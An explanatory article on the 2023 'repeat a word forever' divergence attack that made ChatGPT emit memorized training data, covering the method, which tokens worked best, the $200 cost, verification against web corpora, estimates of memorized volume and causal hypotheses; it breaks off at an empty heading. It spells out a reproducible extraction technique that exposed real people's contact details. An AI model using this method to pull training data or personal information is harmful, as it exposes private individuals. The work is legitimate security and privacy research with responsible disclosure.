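# Repeated-word prompts that made ChatGPT emit memorized training data, and what they show about the assistant persona

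## How a text predictor becomes a chat assistant, and what it memorizes

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Companies build chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT by training one of these networks on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and then training it further to answer people in conversation. The network memorizes some of the text from the first stage word for word, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print some of that text.

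### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a whole short word or a piece of a longer one, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands or more. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

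Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that real documents get a higher probability. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the network. The program can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or pick at random from the more likely ones (sampling).

A base model is a language model that has had only this training. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. An answer is one plausible continuation among several, and nothing in the training so far favours it.

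Training documents vary in length, but the network trains on sequences of a fixed length, so developers join the documents end to end in random order and cut the result into equal pieces. Between documents they put a document-boundary token, a special token that stands for no word. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used this layout for a set of models they trained to study memorization. A recipe might come directly before a court ruling, and the boundary token is the model's cue that the recipe won't help predict the ruling. Nasr and colleagues describe the model as learning to "reset" at the token, which means it disregards everything earlier and predicts as if at the start of a new document. Developers call the token end-of-text or beginning-of-sequence, depending on the model. OpenAI prevents its customers from inserting it into their prompts.

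### Post-training and the chat format

Post-training, called alignment in the 2023 paper, is the later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the model from which the first ChatGPT developed, on chat sessions that people had written to show what a good assistant does. It then had 40 contractors rank different responses, and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a higher score, to move the model towards the kind they preferred.

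Post-training produces the assistant persona, the stable and helpful character in which the model answers by default. A base model can produce something similar for a while if the prompt looks like a transcript, with a user's question followed by "Assistant:", because the most likely continuation is an answer. But the base model will then write the user's next question too, since that is how transcripts continue. Post-training can also teach the model to decline certain kinds of request.

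A chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. It receives the conversation as one long text, with labels that mark whose turn it is. A system message, in which the developer sets out how the assistant should behave, comes first, followed by the user's turn and then the assistant's. The chat software adds the label that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text from there.

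The chat format interferes with the simplest test for memorized text. With a base model, a researcher types the first half of a passage and checks whether the model produces the second half. In a chat, the half-passage sits inside the user's turn, followed by an assistant label that the user cannot remove, and what normally comes after that label is a reply to the passage. Nasr and colleagues tried the test on ChatGPT with a short text about the BBC that breaks off just before the number of staff, asking it to write the words out and continue. ChatGPT apologized and said they had not provided complete information about the staff, but they went on to show that the model had memorized the passage. They name two obstacles, the chat format and a trained tendency to avoid reciting, and it is hard to tell from a reply like this which one was at work.

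### What counts as memorized

Every language model memorizes in a loose sense, since it learns things like spellings and postcodes from its training text. Research on memorization mostly uses a narrower sense, in which the model reproduces a piece of that text exactly. Nasr and colleagues count only verbatim copies, partly because exact matches are much easier to search for at scale. They give two definitions, in which Gen(p) is the text that a model generates from a prompt p.

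- Extractable memorization: a string x from the training set is extractable if someone without access to that set can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- Discoverable memorization: for a training passage that consists of a prefix p followed by a continuation x, the continuation is discoverable if Gen(p) = x.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second definition with an invented example. Suppose the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is discoverable if the model produces it when given the first four words. It is also extractable if someone who has never seen the record can find a prompt that makes the model produce it, even if that prompt doesn't resemble the original sentence.

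Extractability is the definition that matters for privacy, because it describes what an attacker can do. Discoverability is easier to measure, but only for someone who holds the training text, which for a commercial model usually means the company. Most, but not all, extractable text is also discoverable. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model whose training data is public. Of about 5,000 sequences that the model completed correctly from their true beginnings, 1,799 also turned up when the researchers prompted it with random snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. Another 618 turned up that way although the model had failed to complete them from their true beginnings. The researchers suspect that greedy decoding caused these failures, since it tries only one path.

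A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized something. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of their test sequences when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. (They deliberately filled the test set with text that recurs in the training data, so the percentages are a poor guide to training text in general.) Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave the opening digits of pi to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continued correctly for 25 digits under greedy decoding, and for 799 when they put the words "pi is" in front.

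### The GPT-2 precedent

The extraction of text from large language models began with that 2020 study. Earlier attacks had worked on small models in artificial conditions, or had needed an attacker who already knew which secret to look for. Carlini and colleagues argued that a large model can memorize a small number of passages even if, on average, it predicts its training data hardly better than new text. Others had reasonably taken that small average gap as evidence that large models would not leak, since a model that has memorized its training data should predict it much better than new text.

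The researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long, and then looked for those most likely to be copies of training data. Picking the samples to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability worked badly, because large models also assign high probability to the same phrase repeated over and over. Comparing GPT-2 with another measure of predictability, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program, and picking text that was unusually predictable only by GPT-2's measure worked better. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates by hand with web searches, and OpenAI confirmed the matches against the training data. They identified 604 distinct memorized passages, including news reports, error logs, software licences and the contact details of private individuals.

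For a third of the samples, the prompt was a single special token that marks the start of a text. GPT-2 wrote these documents from the beginning without being given a subject, and they yielded 191 of the memorized passages. Prompts taken from web pages yielded 273.

### Why repeated passages stick

*FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorization, calls the effect of repetition in training data the field's "most widely corroborated result" in its literature review. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once.

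Web text contains many such sequences. Developers usually remove duplicate pages, but a quotation, legal notice or advertisement can recur on thousands of otherwise different pages. A passage can also recur within one page. Carlini and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 an 87-character random string that appeared ten times in one training document and in no others. Training went through the whole collection about 12 times, so the model processed the string roughly 120 times.

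To test whether repeated text is simply easier to predict, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a similar-sized GPT-2 model with different training data. It completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for the model that had trained on them. Wei and colleagues provided stronger evidence by controlling the repetition themselves. They randomly assigned texts to appear in the training data between zero and 256 times, and trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of repeats, the models with the larger training set memorized less, so memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to everything else. It also depends on timing. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the final model, and texts confined to the last quarter were memorized better than texts spread throughout.

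This looks like forgetting, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) investigated the mechanism. Each training step shifts the model's parameters in some direction. The study used a cosine to measure how much the shift from one piece of text helps or harms the prediction of another. The cosine is positive if the shift helps, negative if it harms, and near zero if it makes almost no difference. For memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data, shifts from the rest of the data were harmful through most of training. The model keeps losing such a passage, and each new occurrence restores it. For memorized passages that occur five times or fewer, the values were near zero, so other training barely affected them, which would explain how they last without frequent repetition. The study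 used only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the training steps instead of replaying the originals, so the mechanism is plausible but not settled.

Removing duplicates from the training data should therefore reduce memorization. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on text without repeated passages emitted about 20 times less training text than one trained with them. Nasr and colleagues saw hardly any benefit in Pythia, a family of open research models trained with and without deduplication, and they blame a coarse method that left many repeated passages in place.

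If training on other text gradually erases memorized passages, post-training might too, since it is further training on different material. Carlini and colleagues raised that possibility in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and left it for others to test.

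## What happened when ChatGPT was told to repeat one word forever

The attack that Nasr and colleagues published in 2023 required no technical skill. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI then offered to developers and used in ChatGPT, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, gives the prompt, which already contains "poem" 50 times, so the repetition was well under way before the model wrote anything.

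### One run from start to finish

ChatGPT wrote "poem" several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. In the researchers' main example, this text was a real person's email signature, including contact details.

The researchers call this switch "divergence". In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues define a divergent response as one in which the model first performs the repetitive task correctly, then starts writing something else. Immediate refusals don't count, nor do replies that end after the last repetition.

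The text after the switch was often nonsense, but in a small share of runs it contained passages copied word for word from the training data. To collect these passages, the researchers sent the same kind of request many times and searched the text after the repetitions for copies. This procedure is called the divergence attack. An attacker has little control over which passages come out, since the request doesn't mention any of them.

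Nasr and colleagues published one complete run, for the word "book". ChatGPT repeated the word correctly for a while and then diverged, and most of the transcript reads like a series of blogs about fantasy novels for young readers. One review, of a volume in the children's series *The Spiderwick Chronicles*, opens with the title, authors, publication date and publisher, and ends with an appeal to buy the bloggers a coffee. Reviews of two other novels follow, then a competition to win signed paperbacks and the timetable of a "blog tour", in which a different website promotes the book each day. The timetable covers four weeks of April 2017 and correctly skips the weekends. After some author biographies and two more timetables, one of them eight weeks long, the transcript ends just after the heading of another biography.

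Nothing in these reviews, timetables and biographies sounds like an assistant. ChatGPT does not apologize, offer help or mention the request to repeat a word. The text often uses "I", but the speaker is a blogger who loves fantasy and can't wait for the next book in the series. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave ChatGPT a meaningless five-token fragment of Wikipedia and asked it to write the fragment out and continue from there. ChatGPT copied the fragment, then greeted the user and asked how it could help, so strange input alone did not make it drop the assistant persona. The "book" run is a single example that the researchers picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT returned to its usual manner after diverging.

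Much of the "book" transcript is not copied text. The researchers coloured it by how many consecutive tokens match a large reference collection of web text, and they warn that short matches mean little. The collection contains the phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", for instance, but a model could easily write those words without having memorized them. By contrast, the researchers consider a biography of the novelist Holly Black, which lists her books series by series, far too long and specific to match by chance. Other parts look invented. In one novel's plot summary, the heroine has to choose between a man called Fowler and "a soldier named Fowler", a mistake that a real publisher's summary would be unlikely to contain. The model seems to have written plausible book-blog text, copying exactly wherever it had memorized what came next.

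### A chance discovery

Milad Nasr was working on attacks for an unrelated paper on 11 July 2023 when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes responded very strangely to prompts telling it to say "poem poem poem". The team did not understand what they had found until 31 July, when they first compared the output with The Pile, a public collection of training text they knew from earlier research. Long sequences of words appeared in both.

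Nasr and colleagues credit several researchers with independently discovering the same trick in early August, among them nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models. None of these researchers realized that the model was reproducing its training data, and Nasr's team had also missed this at first.

Ordinary users saw the behaviour too. BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain* describes a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT to reply with only the letter A, as many times as it could. After a long row of As, ChatGPT began advertising French bulldog puppies with vet checks and a one-year health guarantee. The news site Futurism then tried other letters. The letter D led to guitar chords and song lyrics, then a jumble of song recommendations and religious references.

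BGR remarked that the puppy advertisement looked like text from a breeder's website, but treated the episode as a glitch. That was understandable, because a language model can invent a convincing puppy advertisement, and a reader can't tell an invented one from a copy without finding the original. The researchers were already working on memorization and had a searchable collection of training text, but they still took almost three weeks to make the comparison. By the time their paper came out, OpenAI was reporting a hundred million weekly users, and the researchers knew of nobody else who had recognized the copying.

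The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August. Security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly, and the team published on 28 November, when the 90 days were up.

### What 200 dollars of queries produced

Nasr and colleagues paid OpenAI about $200 in fees and recovered over 10,000 different memorized passages from gpt-3.5-turbo. Each passage had to include at least 50 consecutive tokens, or roughly 38 words, that also occur in the reference collection. Their 2025 version reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, although its introduction still gives the older figure of more than 10,000.

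Several hundred of the passages are over 1,000 characters long, and the longest, a website's terms of service, is over 4,000. The model emitted 93% of the passages only once, 4% twice, and 0.05% ten times or more. A small pool of extractable passages would have produced many more repeats, which suggests that the $200 spent had reached only part of what the attack could extract.

The researchers printed the 100 longest passages, and they are a mixed collection. They include:

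- a disclaimer from an investment research company, and the terms and conditions of online shops
- a Python script that trains a simple classifier on a table of social network advertisements
- the explanation of "proof-of-work" from the paper that introduced Bitcoin
- the genealogy of Jesus from the Gospel of Luke
- the opening of a short story by Nathaniel Hawthorne
- the abstract of a study of how a potential cancer drug affects immune cells
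- a list of country codes in alphabetical order.

Several others jump between unrelated subjects, for example from a canyon in Alabama to country music to machine guns. They look like text from spam websites, which combine pieces of other pages to attract search traffic.

Websites copy many of these texts from one another, which fits the earlier evidence that repetition in the training data drives memorization. Even an email signature may be repeated often, since it appears at the end of every message its owner posts to a public mailing list.

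The model also produced shorter passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and bibliographic details of hundreds of research papers. It produced many fragments of JavaScript too, which had probably entered the training data because nobody had fully removed the code from the web pages. Sometimes it spliced two memorized texts together, as in one output that mixed the wording of the GPL and the MIT licence, two standard open-source software licences.

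The random identifiers in the output are the strongest evidence of memorization. The model produced, for example, an exact Bitcoin address and working web addresses that contain long random strings. A model that has learned how poems usually go might reproduce a line of one by luck, but it has practically no chance of guessing a long random string, so it must have memorized these identifiers.

The repeated word evidently still had some influence on the subject of the text after the model diverged. Prompts with the words "book" and "poem" produced text from novels and poems. Explicit words were more likely to produce explicit material, which included pornography, dating websites and text about guns and war. The 2025 version by Nasr and colleagues adds an automated check with Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. It gave 133 of the extracted samples a score above 50%.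 The connection between word and subject was loose, though, as "poem" also led to the email signature.

The 404 Media article *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* traced passages from ChatGPT's published output to CNN, the book-review site Goodreads, personal blogs, fan wikis, a casino wholesaler and anonymous internet comments. Using Google Books, the reporter also found the run of repeated "book"s in a children's book of maths problems. That match is probably a coincidence, and Nasr and colleagues excluded highly repetitive strings from their count to avoid such cases.

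### Personal data

Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 responses to measure how often the attack exposed personal information. They searched for the typical patterns of phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses and street addresses. They also had a language model look for items that fixed patterns miss, such as names, birthdays, social media handles and email addresses with the punctuation spelled out as words. Then they looked up each candidate in the reference collection to check that ChatGPT had not invented it.

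The lookup confirmed personal information in 16.9% of the responses. Of the responses that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% actually did. An attacker without a reference collection would therefore usually have been right to assume that such details were genuine.

The 16.9% figure, which featured in press coverage, is easy to misread. It represents about 2,500 responses, yet the researchers write that they recovered the personal information of "dozens of individuals". They do not explain the gap, but their broad definition of personal information probably accounts for much of it. The definition includes web addresses, and a search pattern for street addresses will match company offices as well as homes. The 2025 version by Nasr and colleagues reports a narrower measure. Automated tools found a phone number or email address in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent responses (9.5%), though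 the paper cautions that such tools make mistakes.

The lookup could confirm only details that were already in a public dataset of web text. If OpenAI had trained the model on private documents and ChatGPT had recited one, the lookup would have found no match, and the researchers would have had to treat the text as invented. Their figures therefore measure only how much public personal information came out. Justin Sherman, founder of the advisory firm Global Cyber Strategies, rejects the argument that ChatGPT revealed no secrets because the confirmed details were already public. In comments to Iyer (2023), in *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*, he calls the "publicly available information" approach to collecting training data "incredibly reductive and outdated".

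### Which words worked

Nasr and colleagues found that the attack worked only with words that are a single token. With words of two or more tokens, ChatGPT never diverged. It either kept repeating the word correctly or declined, replying that following the request "would not be productive". A working assistant might do either, so the instruction to repeat something endlessly was not enough to disrupt the persona. The researchers offered some hypotheses but could not explain why the number of tokens matters so much.

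Single-token words also differed greatly in how often they made ChatGPT emit training data. "Company" did so over 164 times as often as "know". In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues chart the results for about a hundred tokens, including single letters and punctuation marks. "Company" and "one" ranked highest, followed closely by the letters "b" and "j", while "know", "thing" and "to" produced almost nothing. "Poem", the word that made the attack famous, ranked slightly below the middle.

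This ranking has no obvious pattern. "One" and "to" are both among the most common words in English, so frequency alone can't explain it, and single letters appear at both ends. Nasr and colleagues identify two separate effects. Some words cause divergence less often than others, and some lead to less copied text even when the model diverges. The chart combines the two, so a low score for a word like "know" could come from either effect.

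These differences may explain why the trick seemed unreliable to people who tried it casually. BGR's writer asked ChatGPT to repeat Z, A, H and P, and then a Japanese character, and it never broke down. The writer suspected that results varied or that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. A few failures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but some tokens work over a hundred times better than others, so it's a reasonable guess that the writer was unlucky in the choice of characters.

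The word "forever" was unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues could also cause divergence by prompting with a single token and no instruction to repeat it endlessly, and they often saw the break after fewer than 200 repetitions. The Reddit user who got the puppy advertisement had asked only for as many As as possible. These attempts worked without an impossible order, but like the other successful ones, they involved a long run of one token.

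## How the researchers knew the text was copied, and how much there was

OpenAI kept gpt-3.5-turbo's training data secret, so outsiders could not search it for ChatGPT's output. The GPT-2 study had the same problem and relied on manual web searches, which are too slow for more than a couple of thousand samples. Nasr and colleagues had far more text to check, so they built a searchable substitute for the training data.

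### A substitute for the secret data

The researchers combined four public collections that other developers had compiled for training language models. These are the sizes after the removal of duplicate documents:

- The Pile (400 gigabytes), a mixture that includes Wikipedia and computer code
- RefinedWeb (1,080 gigabytes), mostly pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web
- RedPajama (2,240 gigabytes), an imitation of the training data of Meta's LLaMA models
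- Dolma (5,600 gigabytes), mostly Common Crawl pages, with some code and scientific papers.

The four collections total about 9 terabytes. If a long, distinctive passage in ChatGPT's output also appears in them, the model almost certainly learned it in training rather than producing it by coincidence. This holds even if OpenAI used none of the four collections, because it drew on much of the same public web.

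A missing match is much weaker evidence than a match, because OpenAI may have had text that the four collections lack. The researchers expected this to matter less than it might seem, because models mostly memorize text that recurs in their training data, and text that recurs across the web is likely to appear at least once in the four collections.

Dolma, the largest collection, contained the most matches, but The Pile contained more than RefinedWeb, even though RefinedWeb is over twice as big. Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI's data resembled Dolma or The Pile more than RefinedWeb.

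### Searching with a suffix array

Reading through 9 terabytes for every phrase would take far too long. The researchers used a suffix array, which is a sorted list of all the places in a text where a phrase could begin. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The word "banana" has six suffixes, and in alphabetical order, with positions counted from 0, they are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
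|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| ana | 3 |
| anana | 1 |
| banana | 0 |
| na | 4 |
| nana | 2 |

Every phrase in the text is the beginning of some suffix, so a program can find it the way a person finds a name in a phone book. To look for "nan", the program starts near the middle, at "anana". "Nan" comes later in the alphabet, so the program discards the first three entries. The middle of the remaining three is "na", which also comes before "nan". Only "nana" is left, and it begins with "nan", so the phrase occurs at position 2. A search for "nab" would end at the same entry, which does not begin with "nab", so that phrase is absent.

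The array stores only the positions (5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2), and the program looks up the letters in the original text. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so doubling the text adds only one comparison. A text of nine trillion characters would need about 43 comparisons.

The drawback was that the array for the reference collection took up 45 terabytes, five times as much as the text. The researchers split it into 32 parts, each small enough to fit in a computer's memory, and searched them one after another. Building the array and running every search for the 2023 paper, including the searches for other models, took three weeks on one machine with 176 processor cores.

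### Why 50 consecutive tokens

Short matches can arise by chance, so the researchers needed a length at which this stops happening. They took news articles written after the RedPajama dataset was created, so the articles could not be in it, and looked for the longest runs of tokens that also appeared in the dataset. Apart from direct quotations, no run was longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that to 50 to be safe.

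The exact threshold of 50 tokens is a convention. Nasr and colleagues also tried other lengths, such as 40 and 100 tokens, which changed the totals but not the ranking of models by how much they had memorized.

A model can write a long list of consecutive numbers without having memorized any particular list, and the list will still match some web page. To exclude such matches, the researchers required matching text to have high entropy, meaning its tokens had to be varied and hard to predict. The filter was not perfect, because the 2025 version of the paper by Nasr and colleagues quotes an extracted string of letter pairs in alphabetical order ("pg ph pi pj" and so on), which a model could continue by rule. Because of strings like this, a 50-token match is very strong evidence of memorization but not quite proof.

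### What the automatic search missed

The researchers checked 494 outputs by hand to find out how many copies the reference collection had missed. They cut each output into 50-token pieces, searched Google for every piece, and counted a piece as memorized if some web page contained it almost word for word. They found 150 copies this way, compared with 70 from the automatic search.

The two counts followed different rules, so the difference between them doesn't justify doubling all the other figures. The people searching Google accepted near-copies. The automatic count required at least 80% of an output's tokens to lie in exact 50-token matches, so an output with one copied paragraph in the middle of invented text could fail. The gap comes partly from this stricter rule and partly from pages that the collection lacks, and the published numbers don't separate the two. Both lower the automatic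 count, so the published totals for ChatGPT are probably too low.

An earlier estimate had made the collection look more complete than the manual check did. The researchers tested smaller random samples of the reference text and found that 200 gigabytes would have revealed slightly under 20% of the copies. Extrapolating from these tests, they predicted that a collection twice the size would reveal only about 20% more. That prediction assumes the added text would be of the same kind. Google's index covers many sites that none of the four collections included, which may be why the manual check found so much more.

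The 150 copies are 30% of the sample, but copied text made up a far smaller share of ChatGPT's output in general. Nasr and colleagues describe the sample as "potentially memorized strings", so they seem to have chosen outputs that looked likely to be copied.

They also used the sample to test whether an attacker could recognize copies without a reference collection, reusing the GPT-2 study's comparison between the model and a file-compression program. Only a little over 30% of the outputs this method picked turned up on the web, hardly more than in the sample as a whole. It is therefore hard to see what it added, although they call its precision high.

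### How often the model emitted copied text

The researchers measured the emission rate as the share of generated tokens that belong to a 50-token sequence found in the reference collection. For ordinary prompting, they used random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. They gave these to most models directly, but asked ChatGPT to write them out and continue. Of the 50 million tokens ChatGPT generated, about 10,000 (0.02%) were memorized. Even OPT 1.3B, a small and rather weak model from Meta, had a higher rate. This test alone would suggest that ChatGPT had memorized almost nothing.

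The divergence attack raised the rate about 150 times, to roughly 3%. A comparison in the 2025 version by Nasr and colleagues implies 2.9%. The researchers have also mentioned a rate of over 5% for their "strongest configuration". They didn't specify what that was, but it may just have used the words that produced the most memorized text.

| Model | Prompt | Memorized share of output |
|---|---|---|
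| gpt-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | Wikipedia snippets | 0.02% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | one word repeated | about 3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Wikipedia snippets | 0.852% |
| LLaMA 65B | Wikipedia snippets | 0.789% |
| OPT 1.3B | Wikipedia snippets | 0.031% |

The 2023 paper also states that ChatGPT under attack emitted training data three times as often as "the base model". This ratio is the second figure in the table divided by the third, and the claim is much weaker than it sounds.

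One problem with the ratio is that the researchers used the repeated-word prompt on ChatGPT, because they had found that it worked, but gave the instruct model random snippets. The ratio therefore reflects both the difference in prompts and the difference between the models. Nasr and colleagues give no emission rate for the instruct model under the repeated-word prompt, so a fair comparison on that prompt isn't possible. When both models got random snippets, the instruct model emitted about 40 times more training text than ChatGPT.

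The other problem is that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is not a base model. OpenAI had post-trained it to follow instructions, though not to hold conversations, and outsiders had no access to the real base model. The 2023 paper calls the instruct model "the base model" in one place and "still aligned" in another, while the 2025 version presents it as not aligned but also lists it as "instruction tuned".

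The label matters because post-training can suppress much of a model's copying. Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, so the two can be compared. In tests by Nasr and colleagues for the 2025 version, the largest base model had a rate of 4.11%, and its chat counterpart, given the same snippets, produced no memorized text. If OpenAI's instruction training hid any of what its base model had memorized, the true base rate was higher than 0.852%, and ChatGPT's rate under attack was less than three times as high, or no higher at all.

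The 0.852% is not very stable either. For the 2025 version, the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 snippets and got 2.48% for the instruct model and 0.08% for ChatGPT. They don't discuss the difference. In a sample this small, a few long copies can change the result a lot, so the larger tests are probably the better guide. Still, the attack's 2.9% is only slightly higher than 2.48%.

The 150-fold increase is more reliable because it compares two prompts on a single model. With the newer baseline of 0.08%, it would shrink to about 36-fold, which is still large. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 in which extraction was still a risk for commercial models.

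### Estimating the total

An emission rate does not measure how much a model has memorized, because it counts repeated text. A model that recited one licence agreement over and over would have a very high rate while revealing almost none of its training data. In the researchers' tests, a RedPajama model with 7 billion parameters had almost twice the emission rate of LLaMA 65B, but both produced about 2.9 million different sequences.

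For ChatGPT, the measured total is the 10,000 or so passages that the researchers bought for $200. Everything beyond that is extrapolation.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They can catch and mark N fish, release them, catch K fish later, and count the number L that are marked. The estimated population is then N × K / L. This works only if every fish is equally easy to catch. A model emits some memorized passages far more often than others, so the formula would give a total that is much too low.

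The researchers used Good-Turing estimation instead, which does not need that assumption. It starts from the observation that things seen only once are a good guide to how much remains unseen. In its simplest form, the chance that the next memorized passage will be a new one is

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of memorized passages collected so far, including repeats, and N₁ is the number of passages that have appeared exactly once. The published frequencies for ChatGPT allow a rough calculation. Out of every 100 different passages, about 93 appeared once, 4 appeared twice, and the other 3 appeared at least three times. That makes at least 110 appearances, so the chance of a new passage was at most 93/110, or about 85%.

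This chance falls as the collection grows, so a single calculation is not enough. The researchers simulated further output:

1. Count how often each memorized sequence has appeared.
2. Use the counts, smoothed to make the figures for rare sequences less erratic, to estimate the chance that the next sequence is new and the chance that it repeats a known one.
3. Pick an outcome at random according to these chances and add it to the counts.
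4. Return to step 2, and after many rounds see how many different sequences there are.

For ChatGPT, the simulation gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues call this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate", because the method needs a great deal of data and underestimates the total without it. They had seen this with GPT-Neo 6B, whose output they could generate in bulk. From the first billion tokens, the method predicted about 3.6 million sequences, but with 500 times as much output, the researchers extracted over 30 million. The prediction became reliable only after about 500 million extracted examples, and for ChatGPT they had less than a thousandth of that.

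They therefore made a second, looser guess. They plotted how quickly new sequences appeared as the extracted text accumulated, and found that ChatGPT produced new ones at a higher rate than any of the open models, with little sign of slowing down. If its curve went on to behave roughly like GPT-Neo's, they reasoned, ChatGPT had memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. (The sequences must overlap for these two figures to agree. Fifty tokens are about 250 characters, so 200 million separate sequences would fill 50 gigabytes.)

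A language model could plausibly hold a gigabyte of memorized text. GPT-Neo 6B emitted nearly that much, although the model itself can be compressed to a few gigabytes. But the researchers had observed only the very beginning of ChatGPT's curve, and they could not check whether the rest would follow the curve of a different model trained on different data. They expected the true total to be higher than a gigabyte, partly because the estimate covers only text that also occurs in their reference collection. The figure is best treated as an informed guess about the order of magnitude, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the passages they actually recovered.

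## Why repeating a single token breaks the model

In OpenAI's 2023 models, a long run of "poem" eventually made another "poem" less likely. This is surprising because language models are normally good at copying, and after 200 copies of the same word, the next word should be one of their easiest predictions. Models sometimes even get stuck in loops unprompted. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for the cause of such loops in three English models and one Japanese model. They compared the models' internal activity before and after a loop began, and found neurons (single units of the network) that become more active the longer the repetition lasts. This suggests that a long run of a word should make the model more likely to repeat it.

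### The sudden drop

Nasr and colleagues measured how likely gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was to repeat a word once more after a given number of repeats. They used this model, the non-conversational version of gpt-3.5-turbo, because OpenAI published its token probabilities but not those of gpt-3.5-turbo. They tried 40 different words and took the median.

For single-token words, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand.

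Even a 90% chance of repeating the word is low for such a simple task, because the model will produce only nine more copies on average before something else comes up. It could easily return to the word after that, though, whereas a model with a 0.1% chance almost certainly won't.

The instruct model could repeat a two-token word thousands of times, which makes a much longer text, so the length of the task can't be the problem. The rarity of endless repetition in training data isn't enough to explain the failure either, since endless repetition of longer words is presumably just as rare. Nasr and colleagues had no explanation for the difference between single-token and longer words, though they describe the effect as easy to reproduce.

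### The document-boundary hypothesis

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" suggests that the model may diverge because a long run of one ordinary token has a similar effect to a document-boundary token, which makes the model start afresh.

A bug in GPT-4 shows how a chat model can respond to a real boundary token. In July 2023, GPT-4 was helping Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, with some code when it wrote the end-of-text token in the middle of a reply and continued with an unrelated passage about obesity (Carlini, 2023, *Little Bobby*). He guesses that OpenAI's software ended a reply only when the model produced a different token, the one that marks the end of a chat turn. GPT-4 would then have continued past the end-of-text token by starting another document, as it had learned to do in its original training. This is one incident with a conjectured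 cause, but it suggests that post-training had not removed GPT-4's response to the boundary token.

To test whether ordinary tokens can have this effect, Nasr and colleagues used LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta whose internals they could inspect. It also diverges after many repeats, although they did not see it emit training data.

A transformer, the type of network behind all the models in this section, processes text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token there. Each layer updates the hidden states in two stages. The attention stage brings in information from other positions. The other stage, called the MLP, contains the neurons and works on each position separately.

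For attention, the network computes three further lists from each hidden state, which are the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the higher its score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the values:

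output at position i = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ

Later positions play no part, a restriction that researchers call causal masking.

Nasr and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B one token repeated many times. At each position, they measured the cosine similarity between the last layer's query and its query at the beginning-of-sequence token, LLaMA's boundary token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. It rose rapidly toward 1 as the token repeated, but showed no such trend in ordinary text sampled from the model.

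The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden states, so positions with similar states lead to similar predictions. If the hundredth "poem" has nearly the same state as a boundary token, the model will continue as it would at the start of a document. But the experiment measured only queries, which are one product of the hidden states, and similar queries don't guarantee similar predictions. It also doesn't explain why the queries converge, or why repeating a two-token word wouldn't cause the same failure. Nasr and colleagues present the idea as speculation and invite others to investigate.

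### Attention sinks

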